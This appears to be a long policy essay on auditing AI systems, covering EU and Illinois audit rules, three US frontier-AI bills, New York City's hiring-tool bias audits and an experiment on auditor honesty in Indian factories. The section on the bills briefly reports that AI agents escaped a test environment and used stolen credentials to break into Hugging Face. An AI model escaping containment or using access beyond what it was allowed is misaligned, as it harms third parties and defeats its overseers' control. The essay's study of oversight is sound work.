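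These firms start with a large advantage. In 2017, all but three companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, used them. They also have long experience of shaping the laws that create demand for their work. Two accountants whose names survive in Deloitte and PricewaterhouseCoopers helped write an 1868 British law that required railways to keep accounts in a form the accountants' firms specialised in. Both firms became major railway auditors. For more than a century since, the big firms have promoted laws that require companies to buy audits and resisted laws that specify how auditors must do them.

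Terzis and colleagues see the same influence in Europe. A sentence added after the first draft of the detailed rules for Digital Services Act audits lets a firm audit a platform's algorithms even if it already audits the platform's accounts. Such a firm could lose both contracts over a negative report.

The platform also drafts the benchmarks for its own audit. Suppose a video platform has to show that it limits the harm its recommendations do to teenagers. It might choose a quarterly staff review as its benchmark. The auditor may think the platform should measure what teenagers actually see. Under the rules, the auditor offers that opinion as advice for future years and gives the conclusion "positive with comments". A platform is therefore unlikely to get a bad result for choosing a weak benchmark.

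Auditors may also leave out anything they could not audit if they explain why. Terzis and colleagues fear that auditors will use this clause to avoid the hardest questions, such as a platform's effect on democracy, and concentrate on what they can measure. The clause also lets auditors admit when they can't judge something, as they should. But people who see only the overall conclusion may assume that the auditor checked everything.

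These are predictions based on the texts of the laws, and the actual audits could turn out better. Terzis and colleagues propose modest remedies because they think governments are unlikely to rewrite such new laws. They want regulators to look closely at who is on each audit team and to publish lists of the information auditors should get. They also want auditors to be required to name the documents a company refused to hand over.

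British law already gives the state a larger role. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can appoint a "skilled person" to report on a platform, or approve someone the platform suggests. It can also send its own people to inspect and audit the company. Ofcom plans to use these powers mainly in more serious cases, so it will probably never inspect most platforms.

The AI Now Institute went further in 2023 and argued that audits should not be the main policy response to harmful AI. It worried that audits can strengthen the industry's position, because they treat a harmful product as something to measure and fix when it may be better to ban it. It wanted companies to have to show that they are not doing harm, rather than leaving the public to keep finding it. The Brooklyn tenants who opposed face recognition in their building had a similar complaint.

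This is a good argument against relying on audits alone but a less persuasive one against having them at all, because a regulator that bans harmful products still needs someone to find out which products are harmful.

### Three bills in Congress

In the United States, demand for public inspectors grew after incidents in the summer of 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, reported that an unknown attacker had broken into its systems. Within a week OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials. In September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing and for government-led responses to incidents, with public findings (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026).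 They also wanted the people who make critical safety decisions to be free of pressure to maximise profit, which is hard to achieve inside a company.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audit requirement. The bills differ in how much of the work they would give to public officials.

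| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) | IVOs |
| What a developer must satisfy | Safety standards that the government sets | A licensing system, with approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

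Only the SAFE AI Act would create public inspectors in the full sense. Government evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it, as Hugging Face's experience showed. The regulator could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

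In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs argued for the SAFE AI Act on the grounds that "no industry gets to police itself". Celeste Maloy, then the only Republican behind any of the three bills, described the plan more mildly as bringing in "an outside set of eyes". Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but call the delay its biggest problem.

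Under the MONITOR Act, a public official would decide whether a company may release a model, but private verifiers would supply the test results. This would keep the final decision in public hands, but the official would be poorly informed if the verifiers' testing was not thorough.

The FRONTIER Act would leave the most to private firms. In the version introduced in July, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee the IVOs, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomed the bill but objected that it lacked "truly independent verification" and a requirement to record events as they happen. Without such records, an investigator has to rely after an accident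 on what the company's staff remember or choose to reconstruct.

The small number of frontier AI companies is an argument for government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed federal framework that would rely on private assessors. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing, because there are only about five frontier labs to assess. An inspectorate for five companies could be fairly small. The case for public inspectors is weaker for hiring tools, because many vendors sell them and officials could test only a sample.

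### Public inspectors need staff and independence

The same institute points out that a rule against releasing a model without approval is only as effective as the agency that enforces it. An agency with too few specialists would have to delay models that may be harmless or approve models it has not examined properly. Overworked officials would be tempted to approve, because companies would complain about delays but nobody outside the agency would notice a poor examination.

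Leaving the testing to private firms does not remove this problem, because somebody in government still has to read their reports. Terzis and colleagues worry that an under-resourced European regulator will find it hard to challenge a well-written audit that concentrates on the wrong risks.

Politicians can also put pressure on public inspectors. The Commerce Department already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now given a longer name that includes "Super Intelligence". PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, describes a recent request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. The centre is meant to be an independent division of the department, and the story describes concerns about that independence.

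A request for reports doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, and presidents have good reasons to want to know what a dangerous model can do. But the White House has political as well as safety goals for the AI industry, and a tester who expects an unwelcome finding to cause trouble there may word it more gently.

The government has also influenced releases without any statute that requires its approval. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, describes how OpenAI limited the launch of a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". In July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model, GPT-5.6, for a broad launch. The episode shows that a government can hold back a model, but the public cannot tell from such a clearance which tests the model passed, or whether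 the company simply negotiated well. A licensing law could at least require officials to give reasons for their decisions.

Companies can influence an inspectorate before it exists, too. In October, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model's release legally harder than before. Companies often propose laws, and Congress need not accept this one. But public inspectors depend on lawmakers for their powers and standards, and the companies they would inspect are helping to draft both.

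This doesn't make private auditors more independent, but it does mean that a public inspectorate needs protections of its own, such as a secure budget, a director whom the president can't easily dismiss and a duty to publish its conclusions.

### Why some people oppose mandates

Some opponents object to any state regulation of AI. President Trump warned states not to regulate it, but six months later Illinois and other states were doing so anyway (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). The opposition had little effect on Illinois legislators, who passed the audit requirement by a wide margin.

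Companies have made more specific objections to audit rules, several of them in Europe. The Digital Services Act requires auditors to provide "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a level of confidence short of a guarantee. Google argued that auditors would apply this standard differently because the field was so new and had so few established rules. Booking.com, the travel website, pointed out that other sectors generally reserve reasonable assurance for matters that are "highly quantitative (and even binary) in nature".

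They have a point, because an auditor can check a bank statement to see whether a company received a payment. It is much harder to establish whether a ranking of hotels or videos harms fundamental rights, and two careful auditors could disagree. Terzis and colleagues also find the standard obscure, but they blame the accounting profession's taste for vague language and still want the audits.

Another objection is that too few people are qualified to do the audits. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a July 2026 newspaper column that CPA Practice Advisor republished, says the state's law "describes a profession that does not exist". The criticism is fair, because companies may have to choose between accountants who know little about AI and AI specialists who have never done an audit.

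Companies also worry about exposing their secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry opposition to an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. Under that version, federally licensed IVOs would have audited developers, and each violation would have cost $1 million. One critic attacked the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements.

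Part of this concern is reasonable. An auditor who works for several competitors learns how each builds its products and controls its risks, and may unintentionally carry that knowledge to another. With about five frontier labs and few qualified auditors, this would be hard to avoid. Government evaluators who moved between companies would face the same difficulty. But companies sometimes ask for more secrecy than this risk justifies. Google opposed a European rule that requires the contract between platform and auditor to appear with the audit report, although the contract can show whether the platform restricted the auditor's work.

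Audits can also give false comfort. If an auditor skips the difficult questions and still issues a positive report, customers may trust the system more than they would an unaudited one. AI Now and the opponents of mandates largely agree about this danger, but AI Now wants governments to set firmer rules for companies in the meantime, while the opponents would wait or leave audits voluntary.

The cost to small firms is a weaker objection to most current laws, because lawmakers have usually exempted those firms. The Digital Services Act and the Illinois law, for example, require yearly audits only from very large companies. The objection is stronger for hiring tools. The supermarket's vendor may be a small company, and the cost of an audit could take up a good part of its profit, while a large competitor would barely notice the expense.

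### Whether demand creates a profession

Supporters of mandates reply that auditors will appear once somebody has to hire them. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation behind California's verification bill. He argues that technology moves too fast for fixed rules. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, he calls instead for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

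This makes some sense. Few people will spend years training for a job that nobody has to pay for, so lawmakers who wait for an auditing profession to form before they require audits may wait indefinitely. Illinois also left about 18 months between signing its law and starting the audit duty, which gives firms some time to hire and train people. The deadline under the White House accord leaves much less time.

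The British railway law supports this reply, because demand for audits helped to build large and lasting firms. But the accountants who gained from the law had also helped to write it, and their successors kept control over how they worked, which suggests that demand can create a profession without making it a good one.

Terzis and colleagues sketch three ways in which the market for algorithm audits could develop. The Big Four could buy up the specialist start-ups and settle the methods privately with their clients. The start-ups could stay separate and overtake the Big Four, but investors seeking a return would then influence what the start-ups test. Or universities and non-profits could develop open, peer-reviewed methods and pay for their work with money independent of the companies they audit. Terzis and colleagues clearly prefer the last of these, but they find little in current laws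 that would bring it about.

Freedman's condition that verifiers be accountable for outcomes is also difficult to meet. In an ordinary market, customers stop buying from a firm whose product fails. A verifier's customer is the AI company, which may be happy with a lenient verifier until something goes wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms would attach real consequences to the other duties in a federal scheme, but that turning this principle into a workable legal standard is the hardest part. Without such a standard, verifiers will compete mainly to please the companies that choose them.

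### Audits worth requiring

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, takes a position between these camps. It considers a wide range of designs, from private audits of particular uses to a government body that approves models before release. It argues that good policy on outside assessment is "devilishly tricky", even though such assessment may seem like common sense. A badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people or protect AI companies more than the public.

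These dangers apply to public inspectors as well as private auditors. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act might be excellent at testing whether a frontier model can escape human control and still do nothing for a job applicant whose stammer a hiring tool misreads. Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have no binding federal safety standards to apply, so a developer could advertise a verifier's approval without having met a demanding test.

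The centre cites New York City's law on hiring tools as its example of poor design. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and opponents of mandates can fairly cite it as a requirement that achieved little. But waiting for the auditing profession to mature would not have solved that problem, because more trained auditors would not have widened the law's scope.

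## Can a social value be turned into a test?

New York City's law on hiring tools grew out of a worry that software was treating applicants unfairly. An auditor can't measure fairness directly, so she needs a criterion. This usually means a legal duty, a number that stands for the duty and a threshold for that number, though each step leaves out part of what fairness means.

### From fairness to a threshold

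The supermarket's applicants might mean different things by "a fair chance". One wants the tool to judge her on whether she can do the job, another wants his neighbourhood to get a reasonable share of the vacancies, and a third wants a person to read her application.

US employment law restricts something narrower, called disparate impact, which occurs when a selection method disadvantages a protected group, such as women or Black applicants, whether or not anyone intended it. An applicant whom the tool rejects for a silly reason, such as her choice of font, has no disparate impact claim if it does this equally often in every group.

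To check whether a hiring tool discriminates, regulators compare the rates at which it selects people from different groups. The resulting impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picked the right people. The usual threshold is the "four-fifths rule", a federal guideline under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) points out that this is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the federal agency that uses it calls it "merely a rule of thumb". Employers and vendors still aim for at least 0.8, because a lower ratio can attract regulators and lawsuits.

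Now suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to the supermarket, and that half of each group could do the job well.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Applicants the tool picks | 40 | 36 |
| Qualified applicants the tool picks | 40 | 25 |
| Share of all applicants picked | 40% | 36% |
| Share of qualified applicants picked | 80% | 50% |
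| Share of those picked who are qualified | 100% | 69% |

The impact ratio is 0.36/0.40 = 0.90, well above the guideline, but a qualified man has an 80% chance of being shortlisted and a qualified woman only 50%. The ratio does not reflect this gap because it also counts the 11 unqualified women on the shortlist. A tool could produce this result because it assesses women's applications poorly, or because the vendor added women almost at random until the ratio looked acceptable.

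Regulators still have a practical reason to use the impact ratio, which requires only each applicant's group and whether the tool picked them. Calculating the share of qualified applicants picked also requires knowing which rejected applicants were qualified, and the supermarket never sees those people at work.

An experiment can avoid part of this difficulty because, unlike the impact ratio, it can control for other factors behind a decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes auditing as the use of such experiments. Tests with fictitious applications are one example.

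### Why the measures conflict

A better tool could satisfy every measure in that example by picking 40 qualified men and 40 qualified women. This is possible because the two groups have the same base rate (the share of applicants who are qualified). When base rates differ, some measures of fairness can't all hold at once.

Suppose the job requires a forklift licence, which 60 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women have. A tool that makes no mistakes picks those 60 men and 30 women, and its impact ratio is 0.5. To raise the ratio to 1.0, the tool could pick 45 people from each group. It would then turn away 15 men who have licences and pick 15 women who don't.

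The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. For any group:

selection rate = base rate × share of qualified applicants picked ÷ share of those picked who are qualified

Suppose a tool selects the same share of qualified men as of qualified women, and the people it selects are equally likely to be qualified whether they are men or women. However good the software is, its selection rates for men and women must then differ in the same proportion as the shares of men and women who are qualified.

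Dropping the requirement for equal selection rates still leaves a conflict. The tool might pick 80% of licensed applicants and 10% of unlicensed ones, whatever their sex. It would then pick 52 men, of whom 48 have a licence (92%), and 31 women, of whom 24 do (77%). Its error rates would be the same for both sexes, but the women on the shortlist would be less likely to be qualified than the men.

Choosing between these measures means deciding who should bear the errors, which is why supporters of participatory audits want applicants to help set the criterion. The base rate may also be unfair. Perhaps the supermarket used to pay for men's forklift training but not women's, or "qualified" just means that past managers liked people of that kind. An impact ratio of 0.5 at least prompts someone to ask whether the job really needs the licence, so the ratio is more useful for prompting an investigation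 than for deciding whether a system is fair.

### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, has been in effect longer than any other law that requires bias audits of commercial AI. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless the tool has had an independent "bias audit" within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice of the tool and the characteristics it assesses. The notice explains how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Violations cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

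The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If a tool selects people, the auditor works out the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, racial or ethnic group, and combination of the two. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the overall median.

The median is a poor cutoff for auditing a tool when employers interview only the highest-scoring candidates. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if men have the 20 highest scores, an employer that interviews only the top 20 candidates will interview no women.

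Small groups cause another difficulty. In one of the department's examples, a tool screened 2,571 applicants and selected 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.789 relative to white men. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. To avoid such noisy figures, the rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. That makes statistical sense, but the auditor in this example could then leave out the only ratio below 0.8 among the combined groups. The employer would still have to publish the group's size and selection rate, so a determined reader could calculate the ratio.

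New York City's law sets no threshold for the impact ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. In another of the department's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under this law, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. Strictly speaking, New York therefore requires an evaluation, because the auditor need not apply a criterion or reach a verdict.

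Other laws do even less to turn a value into a test. Terzis and colleagues note that the EU and UK laws on online platforms require companies to assess the risks of their algorithms but don't specify a method. Illinois lets frontier developers write much of their own criterion. New York's law at least makes different auditors calculate roughly the same thing. In *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Groves (2024) counts this standardised test among the law's few successes but warns that a metric can't capture every risk.

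### What the law leaves out

The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability, pregnancy or religion, so it does not help the applicant with a stammer. The law also does not cover software that searches for people who have not yet applied, so a tool that shows the supermarket's vacancies mainly to men would not need an audit.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The choice can change the result. Suppose the tool's impact ratio for women is 0.90 and recruiters then choose from its shortlist with a ratio of 0.85. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it, with a ratio of 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77.

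The rules are also loose about data. Auditors should normally use records of real applicants, but employers that use the same tool may pool their records, so someone who reads the supermarket's audit might learn mostly about other companies. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit did not test the tool at all.

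### Who counts as independent

An auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" and must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, and a vendor may commission an audit of its own tool.

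These rules left room for disagreement. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024 for *Auditing Work*. Some said employers had asked another department of their own company to do the audit, arguing that it was independent enough. The city's rule seems to forbid this. Others disagreed about whether an auditor may also advise the client on how to fix the tool. Some refused to call themselves auditors because they wanted to sell advice.

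Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think it worked well. One compared it to the first pancake, which is always "pretty awful" but has to come before the better ones. Not every firm with published audits agreed to take part, so the interviewees' views may not be typical. But they know the practical problems, and one admitted that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows" of data that would make a client look good.

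### How employers escape

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. That means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If the supermarket gives the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, it needs no audit, but a competitor that uses the same software and gives the score slightly more weight does. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

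Groves and colleagues found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions while the city was writing the rules. Civil society groups wanted to delete the phrase "substantially assist" because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt, but the phrase stayed.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested what an applicant could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each, looking for an audit report and a notice about automated tools.

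| | Employers | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer popular internships, so it provides little evidence about supermarket jobs. It also drew on a list that included employers already known to have published audits, which probably made compliance look higher than it was.

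The researchers couldn't say how many of the other employers had broken the law. An employer for which they found no report might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might consider itself exempt or might have hidden the report on an obscure page of its website. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

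Several auditors also said that they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger lawsuit. When a law requires employers to publish evidence against themselves but hardly punishes them if they don't, the published results will be mostly favorable.

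Other employers gave up the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that several had done much the same, even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters also discriminate and the city does not require audits of them.

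### What the published audits contain

In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. One audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, and a single low ratio puts the audit among the 53%. The later sample was also much larger. But both samples contain only what employers chose to publish. Auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues thought many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below four-fifths for some group.

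Missing demographic data makes the published ratios even less reliable. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation. In several audits, they far outnumbered the applicants whose race and sex were known.

Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much missing data could change an impact ratio by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group. In the city's example, a screening tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84, but the sex or race of another 250 people was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate would be 170/640 and the ratio about 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

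On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure would be 28%. These figures show that a published ratio of 0.84 may be weak evidence that the true ratio is above 0.8, but they don't estimate how many tools discriminate.

New York City prohibits auditors from filling gaps in the data by guessing applicants' race or sex, but some auditors told Groves and colleagues that this happens anyway. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are. Automating the calculations doesn't remove these problems. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program that their audit firm built to run the city's calculations. They list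 unreliable data and the narrow choice of groups among the issues that lawmakers elsewhere should address.

Auditors disagreed even about how to calculate the impact ratio. Under the rule, the impact ratio is each group's rate divided by the highest rate, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. If auditors can disagree about a simple ratio, they will probably disagree much more about whether a chatbot is manipulative or a frontier model is safe.

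### The city hardly enforced it

The department relied on complaints, although few applicants could know they had grounds to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits the state's public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the system "ineffective".

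The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Department officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

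Because of these failures, New York's experience is stronger evidence about weak enforcement than about whether the impact ratio could work. A better measure would not have helped applicants whose complaints went astray. But even perfect enforcement would only have produced more published tables, because the law let employers with very low ratios keep using their tools.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, adopt written procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, though DCI sells these audits and would benefit if employers followed that advice.

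Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's amended Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to a note from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer in Illinois can therefore break the law by using a biased tool, while New York's audit law penalizes only the failure to audit, publish or notify.

### Few tests for whole systems

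Researchers have not yet produced a better test that is ready for auditors to adopt. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and reviewed 58, which contained more than 28 approaches to auditing whole systems, including scorecards, simulations and mobile apps. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed or discussed an approach rather than applying an existing one. The approaches assess qualities such as whether components are compatible and whether people can oversee the system, but few measures exist for the risks that arise when components interact.

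The review ended its search in November 2024 and excluded ISO and IEEE standards, so the field may now be somewhat more orderly than the review suggests. Still, it differs greatly from aircraft certification, which relies on independent auditors, a shared standard and evidence gathered at the same level as the requirement. A requirement for the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. By that rule, an auditor who tests only the software that ranks applications can't establish that the supermarket hires fairly.

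Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 avoid the problem by checking only a company's procedures. Lam and colleagues cite an international assurance standard that defines good criteria as relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The impact ratio is fairly easy to understand but much weaker on relevance and completeness, as the first example, with the qualified women, shows.

### What would settle the question

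Researchers could check whether tests like New York's are reliable by giving several audit firms the same tool and the same records, without letting them confer, and comparing their reports. If the firms disagreed about a hiring tool, there would be little reason to trust a single firm's opinion on something harder to measure.

Employers could check whether the impact ratio reflects fair treatment by interviewing a random sample of the applicants a tool had rejected, without telling the interviewers who had been rejected. This would give a rough estimate of how many qualified people the tool turns away in each group. If many tools with ratios above 0.8 rejected qualified women far more often than qualified men, regulators would need a different measure.

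To find out whether the law changes hiring, researchers would need to know which employers use these tools, including those that consider themselves exempt. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place. A register of the tools would help more, because researchers could then compare hiring by similar employers inside and outside the city, before and after an audit.

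None of these studies could show how many licensed men the supermarket should turn away to hire more women. Lawmakers would have to choose that number openly or leave the choice to whoever writes the audit criterion.

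## Do auditors report honestly when the audited company pays?

A better measure of fairness won't help the supermarket's applicants if the auditor reports the wrong number. In most of the schemes that now require or promise outside audits, the audited company picks and pays the auditor. Evidence from factory audits indicates that this often changes what auditors report, and that the damage depends a lot on whether anybody checks their work.

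### How payment can change a report

The vendor of the hiring tool can influence the audit without bribing anyone. It can talk to three audit firms and hire the one that seems least likely to report problems. It can limit the contract to the software that ranks written applications, leaving out the video interview. The audit firm will certainly hope for next year's contract, and it may also hope to sell the vendor advice on complying with the law, which could bring in more money than the audit. If the vendor controls publication, it may never release a critical report.

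Some of this can happen even when every auditor is honest. Suppose ten vendors commission honest audits, four get bad results, and those four decide not to publish. The public then sees six audits, all favourable. Shopping around for auditors has a similar effect. Some auditors are stricter than others, often for respectable reasons, and if vendors keep choosing the lenient ones, the strict ones will run short of work.

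Illinois and the EU's Digital Services Act both ban fees that depend on the audit's result. The ban is sensible, but it doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please the company in the hope of being rehired, because next year's fee isn't in this year's contract.

Suppose an audit firm calculates an impact ratio of 0.74 for women and could raise it to 0.81 by leaving out some awkward records. Doing so would keep a client worth 500 in future fees, but if someone repeated the calculation and caught the firm, it would lose 3,000 in penalties and other business.

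| Chance of a re-check | Expected penalty | Result of leniency if the vendor chooses and pays | Result of leniency if someone else assigns and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | Gain of 200 | Loss of 300 |
| 20% | 600 | Loss of 100 | Loss of 600 |

When the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, leniency is profitable as long as the chance of a re-check is below one in six (500 ÷ 3,000). If someone else assigns and pays the auditor, the 500 gain from leniency disappears, and even a 10% chance of a re-check is enough to make honesty the better choice.

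Assigning auditors may not be enough to keep them honest, because an auditor can also save money by not doing the work. If making up the results saves 400 in staff time, an assigned auditor who faces a 10% chance of a re-check still comes out 100 ahead on average. The vendor could also secretly pay the auditor. Re-checks make both kinds of cheating more expensive, but neither Illinois nor New York City requires anyone to repeat a sample of audits.

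### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on whether better incentives produce more honest audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to choose and pay an auditor to carry out a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

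Regulators, plants and auditors all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could take away a firm's certificate for false reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

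Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
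- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter got 35,000 and the rest got 40,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had not expected any re-checks. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, and 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below it. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

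Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned them. So the same firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed, and the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants then became cleaner. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants, perhaps because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for some of the difference. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, so the experiment reduced the worst pollution without making many more plants comply.

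Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so their experiment can't separate how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on each other. A higher fee wouldn't help much if nobody checked the readings, and checks would be less effective if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work. There is some separate evidence that the bonus mattered, because reported pollution at the new-system plants jumped just when it began. But this comparison was between one year and the next, and bonuses weren't assigned at random, so something else could have caused the jump.

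The experiment also used retired officials from the regulator to double government inspections at randomly chosen plants, from about two a year to four. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a version for policymakers. The extra visits led to more citations but no clear fall in pollution. The researchers suspect that too many steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. Supporters of public inspectors for AI should take this seriously, since paying for more visits is easier than making sure a bad finding has consequences.

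### What carries over to AI

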